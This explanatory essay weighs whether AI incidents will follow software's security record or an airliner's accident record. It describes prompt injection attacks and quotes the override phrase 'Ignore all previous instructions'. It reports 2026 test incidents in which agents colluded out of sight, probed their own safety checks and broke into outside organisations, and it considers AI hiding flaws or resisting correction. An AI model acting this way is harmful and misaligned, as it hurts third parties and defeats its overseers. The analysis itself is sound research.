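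The point about attackers is strong, and it means that nobody should expect experience alone to improve a security record. The other differences are matters of degree. The flawed control function on the 737 MAX was also a standard design, so every aircraft of its type had the flaw, and ransomware has killed hospital patients. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by an engineer with close to 40 years of experience in the safety of complex systems, treats safety and cybersecurity together. Many software failures, including the CrowdStrike crash, involve no attacker, so the point about attackers gives no reason to set them apart from machine failures.

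Attackers do not always prevent learning. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized more than a hundred American aircraft. Hijackings fell sharply after airports began searching every passenger in 1973, even though hijackers could adapt as hackers do. Airports could search everyone at the same few gates, an advantage most software companies lack. After almost three decades of much safer flying, the attacks of September 2001 killed far more people than all earlier American hijackings combined.

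## Does AI resemble software or an engineered machine?

AI systems are software, but so is certified flight software, whose failure record looks more like an airliner's than a web browser's. Which record AI follows will depend on whether it shares the conditions that slowed learning from failures in ordinary software, such as attackers, constant change and weak outside checks.

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model takes in text, called a prompt, and produces a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies also build agents by giving a model tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can act for its user.

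| Feature | Airliner | Ordinary software | Language models and agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers choose the inputs | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Copies that share a flaw | All aircraft of one type | Every installation | Every user of a model, sometimes of rival models too |
| Time between versions | Years | Days to months | Weeks to months |
| Engineers can locate and repair a fault | Usually | Usually | Rarely |
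| A specification defines correct behaviour | In detail | In part | Only for narrow tasks |
| A regulator must approve release | Yes | Only in some industries | Only in some industries |

AI resembles ordinary software more than it resembles an engineered machine in terms of attackers, shared flaws, speed of change and regulation. But ordinary software is more like an airliner than like a language model in its faults and specifications.

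### Attackers, copies and versions

An airliner's computers get their inputs mostly from its own sensors and crew, while an AI agent reads whatever its task leads it to. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages among the places where an agent may encounter hostile text. Some AI systems, such as a program that looks for tumours in a hospital's own scans, have much safer inputs and are closer to an airliner in this respect.

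All users of a hosted model share the same model, so a trick that works for one person usually works for all. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that from September 2022 to July 2024 the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's best models. Some attacks also work on models from different companies, whereas an exploit for Windows rarely works on a Mac. Using several suppliers may therefore protect customers less with AI than with ordinary software.

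A company can also replace a hosted model for everyone at once. After OpenAI found a new type of attack on its Atlas browser agent in internal testing, it retrained the model and moved all Atlas users to the new version. Windows users, by contrast, can wait weeks for a fix. But frequent replacement makes a year of safe use weaker evidence about the model people are using today.

Regulators were able to ground every Boeing 737 MAX, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that users can remove such a model's safety training with little loss of ability, and that modified versions are already widely available.

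### Faults that nobody can read in the code

Cloudflare's engineers traced their 2025 outage to a file that exceeded a limit of 200 entries. Most of a language model's mistakes cannot be traced to one place like this, because its behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers that a training program adjusted to fit a huge collection of data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which likens scientists' understanding of these models to their understanding of growing brains rather than aeroplanes. By comparison, the developers of a web search engine can investigate why it returned a particular result.

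Since developers can't correct a faulty line of code in the model, they usually retrain it on examples of better behaviour, which is called fine-tuning. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to a bandage, because it blocks one method of attack while similar methods still work. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, or in base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. Retraining can also go too far. Rescorla gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after its developers tried to make it less "woke".

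Repairs to ordinary software also cause new faults, as the FDA's recall figures show. But a programmer can rerun the input that failed to confirm the fix, and read the changed lines to judge what else they affect. After retraining a model, developers know only how it behaves on the prompts they tried. Many models also give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that gets a good answer once may later get a bad one.

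A specification defines what counts as a bug. Williams-King and colleagues report that NASA spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to keep it to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about four in total. Nobody could count a chatbot's bugs this way, because no document specifies the right reply to every question.

Developers also fail to foresee how people will use a model. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe "Sydney", an early Microsoft chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it.

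Simpler AI systems are easier to examine than language models. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a tool from Epic that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly learning to flag patients whose doctors already suspected it. Researchers could identify this mistake because the tool had a list of named inputs, which a language model lacks.

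### Approval before release

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. In the United States and the European Union, a company can release a general-purpose AI model without such approval, just as it can release a browser.

Many of the most dangerous uses of AI need approval. The FDA supervises medical devices that contain AI, and aviation regulators hold AI to the same standards as other equipment. Self-driving car companies can lose their licences. Narayanan and Kapoor think this threat helped make the industry safer, because Waymo, the company with the best safety record, became the most successful. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and later closed. Whether an AI system needs approval depends on its use. A program that reads X-rays in a hospital needs the FDA's permission, but a chatbot that discusses the same patient's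 symptoms may not.

Extending approval to all powerful models would not put AI on the same footing as aviation, because regulators would also need something reliable to check. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other accidents are. They want regulators to compare AI developers' risk estimates with limits set in advance. But they conclude that developers can't currently offer firm guarantees, because nobody understands the models well enough.

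### Which comparison do researchers prefer?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker made the strongest claim for the software comparison in 2016. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" is that every security system eventually fails. As evidence that AI failures are increasing, they list 16 since 1959, ten of which happened in 2015 and 2016.

The list doesn't fit the argument very well. The theorem concerns security, but the list leaves out failures caused by hacking and so contains accidents. It also includes a Go program that lost one game to a human champion, and it doesn't account for how many more people were using AI by 2016. The theorem gives no failure rate. Airliners will also crash eventually, but flying has become much safer.

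Yampolskiy and Spellchecker accept that failures of today's AI are about as serious as ordinary cybersecurity failures. More importantly, they argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. If they are right, a falling accident rate would offer little reassurance.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and expect people and institutions to stay in control of it. In their view, organisations won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, poorly controlled products will fail commercially, and regulation can fill the gaps. They don't think market forces always work. Social media companies neglected safety for years, partly because it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm.

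Narayanan and Kapoor are less optimistic about training models to refuse misuse than they are about accidents. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. They therefore want the main defences to be in email filters, browsers and operating systems, which have long protected people from human attackers. They also recommend established security methods, such as giving each program access only to what it needs.

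The release of browser agents is evidence against the idea that companies wait until AI is reliable before releasing it. OpenAI gave its agent access to users' email and logged-in websites while describing hostile web pages as an unsolved problem. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that booking a trip matters less than driving a car, and that OpenAI designed the agent to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something.

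*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas about accidents to AI. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its users, managers and regulators, and argues that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. Its vision system could not recognise the danger, but investigators also blamed a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla could have prevented such crashes by restricting where Autopilot worked, even without a better vision system.

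Dobbe examines a system's safety by asking whether whoever or whatever controls it has four things: a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, information about what is happening, and an accurate picture of the process being controlled. He argues that the Dutch government's fraud detection did not meet these conditions. An automated risk classification system contributed to false accusations of childcare benefit fraud against more than 26,000 families, many of whom went into debt or lost their homes. The system relied on improper data and did not consider what an accusation would do to a family.

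Dobbe makes a good case that Leveson's methods transfer to AI, but the accident record that came with them may not. Leveson is also sceptical of expressing safety as a probability, so her approach helps engineers decide where to put safeguards but doesn't predict how often they will fail.

Some people who work in software security think that AI will be harder to secure than software. *Security Mindset*, an essay by a security tester with more than 20 years of experience, describes a client who failed every year to fix cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. Each year the client blocked the exact attack from the last test, and the tester found another. The proper fix was to make the browser treat anything a visitor had typed as plain text, but the software industry learned this only after many failures.

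The tester eventually found ways to make it impossible for programmers to introduce about 80% of the types of web flaw. The essay argues that making very capable AI pursue the right goals will be many times harder, because people may not survive enough failures to learn from them. The author admits this claim rests on intuition. The claim is also less relevant to current models, which fail often enough to give people plenty of examples to learn from.

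Williams-King and colleagues also expect attackers to keep winning, but only until developers design models to be secure from the start. They compare this change to the switch from C and C++ to memory-safe languages such as Rust.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

The best current test of that prediction is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. It resembles SQL injection, a website attack named after the language most databases use for commands.

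Suppose a website pastes whatever a visitor types in a search box into a database command. An attacker can type text that ends the search and adds a new command, such as one to list every customer's password. The database runs both because it receives them as one piece of text. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the visitor's text as something to search for, whatever it contains.

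In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why language models have no such remedy. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to judge a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. The model predicts the next piece of text from the request and the CV together. Developers can train it to give more weight to the recruiter's words, but nothing in the model strictly separates instructions from data.

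David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He recommends assuming that attackers can fool the model and limiting what it can do. An agent that reads a stranger's email, for example, should have no more power than its owner would give that stranger, and ordinary code should enforce the limit.

SQL injection also shows how slowly the software industry adopts even a complete fix. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare on websites only after another decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C warns that prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their products.

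### Has prompt injection become rarer?

Two weeks after the NCSC article, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compared it to scams that target people. OpenAI had trained an AI model to attack its browser agent by trial and error. In one test, the attacking model wrote an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

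Anthropic measured the problem in November 2025 with an automated attacker that could make 100 attempts in each test environment and adapt its approach. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Claude model | Model alone | With older safeguards | With newer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
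| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The newer safeguards prevented at least 80% of the attacks that worked on each model alone. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with the more robust Opus 4.5 prevented only about 42%. This supports the NCSC's advice to put protection around the model. Anthropic still described an attack success rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

Results improved further in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it had two additional layers of protection, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, 3.7% of attacks succeeded.

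It is too early to call the problem solved. If the 129 scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and criminals will keep looking for ways around the new layers.

A broader test by the security firm Gray Swan found larger differences between companies. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

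| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

OpenAI's best result barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so newer models aren't necessarily safer. Rankings also depend on the test. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test but better on the browser test without added protection, where only 0.93% of attacks succeeded.

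A low failure rate also protects people less against attackers than against accidents such as plane crashes, because attackers decide how often to try. Opus 5 gave in to a single attempt 0.2% of the time. If an attacker sent a hostile email to a million people whose agents were equally vulnerable, about 2,000 agents would follow its instructions.

Schneier concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One of his readers objected that the research he linked to was about users who trick a model directly, and that a different design might separate trusted from untrusted text. The objection seems sound, because the NCSC and OpenAI explain why current models are vulnerable but don't prove that every possible model must be. Rescorla was more careful in his July 2026 summary, writing that nobody yet knows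 how to secure agents completely.

Results since 2025 have been somewhat better than Williams-King and colleagues predicted, because Anthropic sharply cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks without redesigning its models. Prompt injection now resembles memory-safety flaws before Rust, when mitigations made attacks harder but didn't remove the underlying weakness.

### Could accidents and attacks follow different records?

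AI may partly resemble both software and engineered machines. Its accidents could become rarer with experience, as airliner accidents did, while attacks on it follow the same pattern as attacks on software.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* offers some support for this view. It argues that aviation has stayed safe despite many hacks and computer failures because people don't leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Trains also stop when signals fail. If people keep similar control over AI, its mistakes should mostly cause delay and expense, and operators can learn from them.

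The essay is less optimistic about attacks. Until recently, only a few governments could carry out the most destructive cyber operations, and they usually had reasons for restraint. AI makes these operations cheaper and easier, so groups without that restraint may become able to carry them out.

Rescorla also distinguishes safety, where nobody intends harm, from security, where someone does. But he traces both kinds of failure to the same unpredictability, so a model that attackers can easily mislead may also go wrong on its own. He mentions an AI safety employee at Meta whose own agent tried to delete all her messages, with no attacker involved.

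Supervision can also exist in name only. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who must approve every action an AI takes tend to start approving without checking. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler had fallen into the same habit.

People also don't always learn from accidents that involve no attacker, because some are easier to dismiss than a plane crash. The Dutch families and the British postmasters suffered for years because officials trusted a computer's output and dismissed the people who disputed it.

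Attackers are therefore only part of what separates the two records. It also matters whether someone can stop a harmful action in time and whether anyone notices the harm afterwards. Both are reasonably likely when an agent drafts emails for its owner to read and send. If the agent sends emails by itself, the owner may not be able to stop a harmful one or notice the damage it does.

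## What does each base rate predict for AI, and how do the predictions fare so far?

AI resembles ordinary software in some ways and airliners in others, so a forecaster can reasonably start with both base rates. They give different predictions for the same growth in use, and a few years of recorded AI incidents allow a rough first check of those predictions.

### Two forecasts for a tenfold rise in use

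Suppose AI use grows to ten times its present level. In the engineered-systems forecast, harm per use falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative use, as in the learning-curve example at the start, so total harm rises to about 4.8 times its present level. In the simplest form of the software forecast, harm per use stays flat, so total harm rises tenfold.

Both forecasts are illustrative. Airliners improved much faster than 20% per doubling over the past decade, and few software records stayed flat. For example, reported online fraud grew much faster than online shopping, while Linux's faults per line of code fell by more than half.

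The size of the worst event depends on how many harmful events there are and how heavy the tail of their size distribution is. With the tail exponent of 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette found for data breaches, ten times as many events make the typical largest one about 27 times bigger. The learning curve still allows 4.8 times as many events, which makes the typical largest one about nine times bigger. The table varies the assumptions, but it assumes that learning makes harmful events rarer without making them smaller.

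| Fall in harm per use with each doubling | Total harm after a tenfold rise in use | Largest event, tail exponent 0.7 | Largest event, tail exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (software forecast) | 10 times | 27 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 7.0 times | 16 times | 2.7 times |
| 20% (engineered-systems forecast) | 4.8 times | 9 times | 2.2 times |
| 30% | 3.1 times | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | No change | No change | No change |

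Total harm rises in every row except the last, so a rising count of AI incidents fits both forecasts. Harm per use distinguishes them, because it halves in one forecast and stays level in the other.

The two forecasts also differ on the size of the worst event, but only threefold, which makes it a weak test over short periods. With a tail exponent of 0.7, in nine years out of ten the year's largest event would fall in a range whose top is more than 300 times its bottom. A single terrible or quiet year therefore could not show which forecast is better.

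### Who counts AI incidents?

The two main counts of AI incidents use very different methods. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Human editors check each case, mostly against news reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses this database for its yearly totals, which stayed under 100 until 2022 and reached 362 in 2025. The report notes that manual checks improve the records but delay additions, and that English-language media and prominent cases dominate the database.

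Additions have sped up since. The *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 covers 101 new entries, or about 34 a month (Atherton, 2025). The roundup for May to July 2026 covers 148, or about 49 a month (Atherton, 2026). By 16 November the numbering had reached 1828, which means about 60 new entries a month since the end of July.

Entries can be added long after the event, and Atherton warns against treating clusters of them as measures of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched back through the local press. A similar search in any other country might have found as many.

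The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to search news worldwide in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and that its six-month average was 326 a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

The OECD's broader monitor also includes events that harmed nobody, which it calls "hazards" if they could plausibly lead to harm. An AI system writes the explanation for each label. In mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards combined. The hazards included a speech by China's spy chief about foreign misuse of AI. The monitor also counted a public agreement by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development as two separate hazards.

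Both counts miss harm that builds up without a newsworthy event. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the examples of students' overreliance on AI and the damage companion chatbots do to people's relationships. A slow disaster like Horizon could therefore leave few entries until somebody exposed it.

### Incidents per user

OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Dividing the AI Incident Database's yearly totals by these figures gives a falling rate of incidents per weekly user.

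| Year | Incidents | ChatGPT's weekly users late in the year | Incidents per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 100 million | 149 |
| 2024 | 233 | 300 million | 78 |
| 2025 | 362 | 800 million | 45 |

The number of users doubled three times and the rate fell by 70%, or about a third with each doubling. That is faster than the 20% in the engineered-systems forecast.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, reached a similar result. Its index of usage was growing substantially faster than its index of incidents, though the comparison used only three yearly points and a noisy index. According to the report, companies' spending on the most advanced AI also grew by more than 300% in 2025. Incidents rose 55% that year, so incidents per dollar spent fell by more than 60%, while incidents per ChatGPT user fell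 42%.

These rates are flawed partly because they include many incidents that have nothing to do with ChatGPT, such as robotaxi collisions and wrongful arrests after a false facial recognition match. Hoffmann finds that harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is, and many of the systems involved do just one task. A better denominator would count every use of every AI system, but nobody publishes that figure.

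A more serious problem is that the editors may not be keeping up with new AI incidents, as happened with the CVE catalogue before MITRE recruited help. If incidents grew eightfold and the editors had time for only 2.4 times as many entries, the table would look exactly as it does. *The Watchtower Imperative* adds that companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and that laws require them to report only severe ones.

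The ratio may already have stopped falling. The rate of additions to the database was about 78% higher in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier. For the ratio to stay level, ChatGPT would have needed about 1.4 billion weekly users, but OpenAI had announced about 900 million in February. Atherton's work on the backlog could explain some of the increase in additions. User counts may also understate the growth in AI use, because people who let agents work for hours now use AI far more than a weekly user did in 2023.

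A survey doesn't depend on editors. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organisations had experienced an AI incident, and 8% reported one in both 2024 and 2025. Companies used much more AI in 2025, so the unchanged share suggests that the rate per use fell. Among the organisations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share that had one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The share in neither group also fell, from 28% to 21%, so the average number of incidents may not have risen. The survey also misses incidents that companies didn't notice.

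### Where exposure is easier to measure

Self-driving car incidents are the best documented, because California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report collisions and miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, with the official collision reports to check how much news reports alone reveal.

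More than half of the 128 months in the news-based record had no incident, and reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models couldn't establish the level of risk from such data. They recommended that experts use the data to judge which of six phases a type of harm has reached, as health agencies do with epidemics when they can't count every case.

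In the "endemic and unmitigated" phase, incidents per use stay high, as in the software forecast. In the "endemic and mitigated" phase, incidents continue at a lower rate, as in the engineered-systems forecast. Abraham and colleagues also include a worse possibility, in which incidents grow faster than use.

For deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate a real person's face or voice, they had no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. They instead estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, halving the weight of old bookmarks every two years. This measure is crude because many people bookmark programs they never run.

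The self-driving record alternates between crises and recoveries, while deepfake fraud rose to a higher level and stayed there. Engineers can learn from a collision, whereas fraudsters have every reason to keep using a method that works. The evidence is weak because there are only two cases and the denominator is uncertain, but it fits the idea that AI accidents and AI-enabled attacks will follow different records.

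A timeline by MIT researchers similarly shows that the share of incidents they attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that people caused on purpose rose every year. By 2025 about half of all incidents involved systems that generate images, video or voices. These are shares, so the number of accidents may still have risen. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that CrowdStrike saw 89% more attacks by adversaries who used AI, but it also gives no figure for how much AI those adversaries used.

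Independent testers have found that AI safeguards have become harder to defeat, which is the counterpart to rising exploit prices in software. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts took several hours to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, compared with minutes for a model released six months earlier.

### Are the worst AI incidents getting worse?

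Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, so the most severe incidents are getting worse even as the technology matures. Their examples run from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They also report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of firms at once.

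The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. People had already died in accidents involving AI before 2022, including the Tesla driver in Florida in 2016, so the increase applies at most to language models. Many more people also began using those models, and more events from an unchanged heavy-tailed distribution would produce a worse record. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in demand for AI insurance.

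The answer also depends on how much of the harm is attributed to AI. The AI Incident Database lists a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. The strike may be far worse than any incident involving a chatbot if AI was responsible, but it is weak evidence about AI if commanders would have chosen the same target without the system.

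### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI confirmed its agents' likely role in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

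Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests since April. It had set up the tests wrongly, so the models could reach the internet. One model published a malicious package in a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

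Companies other than the model developers have also lost control of such tests. In late October the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran publicly available models in a safety evaluation. According to an Epoch AI report in the AI Incident Database, the agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website and interacted with its employees without the organisation's prior approval. The database also lists an internal agent at Meta that reportedly gave advice which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. That case looks more like an ordinary workplace accident, because a person acted on bad advice and the agent reached no outside system.

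The break-ins partly resemble engineering accidents. In each case a barrier failed, nobody outside the company was attacking it, and the harm was unintended. Anthropic's misconfigured tests closely resemble the wrong settings that take down cloud services. As in aviation, independent experts investigated the Hugging Face attack and published what they found.

Unlike an aircraft, OpenAI's agents searched for weak points in their own safety system. They kept looking until they found an opening, as human attackers do, and hundreds of copies did so together. A barrier that fails once in 10,000 random events may fail almost every time against such a search. These incidents began like engineering accidents and continued like security breaches, and neither the engineering record nor the security record contains many such cases.

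They also caused little lasting damage compared with NotPetya or the CrowdStrike failure, so they would add little to a count of losses. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that the agents had made little effort to hide and that a later group might cover its tracks. Her comparison is a judgement rather than a measurement, but like Geer's example of the Nimda worm, it is a reminder that a near miss can matter more than its damage suggests.

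### Weighting the two classes

Forecasters can give each reference class a weight, average the predictions and adjust the weights as evidence arrives. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that forecasting incidents is established practice in other safety-critical fields, while work on AI incidents still mostly consists of classifying them and looking for causes.

The initial weights depend on judgement. Someone who thinks attackers, shared flaws and rapid updates matter most would favour the software class, while someone who expects close human supervision would favour the engineered-systems class. A forecaster who gave each class 50% in 2023 would have predicted, on average, 7.4 times the harm from a tenfold rise in use (0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 × 10).

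Bayes' rule tells the forecaster how to change the weights:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one class ÷ its probability under the other)

ChatGPT's users grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025. If incidents per user had stayed constant, the 149 incidents in 2023 would have grown to about 1,190 in 2025. If incidents per user had fallen 20% with each doubling of users, there would have been about 610. The database recorded 362, fewer than either prediction.

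To compare the probabilities, the forecaster must decide how far off each prediction could be. Suppose the typical error is a factor of two in either direction, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A count of 362 is then about 3.3 times as likely under the engineered-systems class, which raises the weight on that class from 50% to 77%. The average forecast for the next tenfold rise falls from 7.4 times the harm to about 6.0 times.

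This calculation assumes that the database recorded the same share of incidents in both years. If the editors fell behind, the evidence is weaker, and if they fell far enough behind, it supports the opposite conclusion.

| Share of incidents recorded in 2025, compared with 2023 | Weight on the engineered-systems class |
|---|---|
| The same | 77% |
| Half as large | 56% |
| A third as large | 42% |

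If the share of incidents that the database records fell to about 42% of its earlier level, the counts favour neither reference class. Nobody knows whether it did, so a cautious forecaster would settle near 60%. Better measurement of how many incidents the database misses would change this forecast more than another year of counts.

A forecaster could also weight accidents and attacks separately. Suppose the two cause equal harm today, and the forecaster puts 80% on the engineered-systems class for accidents but only 30% for attacks. After a tenfold rise in use, harm from accidents would be about 5.8 times its present level and harm from attacks about 8.4 times, so attacks would make up 59% of the total. These figures are no more reliable than the weights, but they make it easier to see where forecasters disagree.

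### Systems that pursue goals

The main objection to using these base rates for AI is that neither class contains a technology with goals. A capable AI system with the wrong goal might resist being fixed and hide its flaws from the people looking for them, which a broken airliner or a buggy program does not do. It could behave well while people were watching, so a good record would be weak evidence about what it would do later. It might also cause serious harm without first causing the many small accidents from which engineers usually learn.

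One reply is that the software class does include actors with goals, namely human attackers. The security record shows what happens when determined people search complicated systems for weaknesses, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved much like those people. Companies also have long experience with employees who misuse their access. On this view, predictions about AI agents should give more weight to the security part of the software record and none to aviation's accident record.

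The second half of that view goes too far, because ordinary mistakes that engineers can fix still cause plenty of AI harm. The reply is also incomplete, because human hackers mostly want money or secrets, can be arrested, can't copy themselves, and depend on the rest of society continuing to function. The security record therefore seems a reasonable guide to agents that people catch within days, but a poor guide to a system that could prevent people from correcting it. Freitas Groff's reference class of large animals that died out after humans arrived does involve goal-directed newcomers, but the comparison is very loose.

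A forecaster can allow for this by giving some probability to outcomes that neither class contains. Suppose that probability is 5%, and that a tenfold rise in use would multiply harm by 1,000 in those outcomes. The average forecast then rises from 6 times the present harm to about 56 times, and the 5% accounts for about 50 of the 56. The two base rates would still help predict an ordinary year, but they would have little effect on the average.

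Incident counts cannot determine that 5% weight. If the unfamiliar outcome had a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, a year without it would lower the weight only to about 4.5%. The objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is strongest here, because the number that most affects the result has the least evidence behind it.
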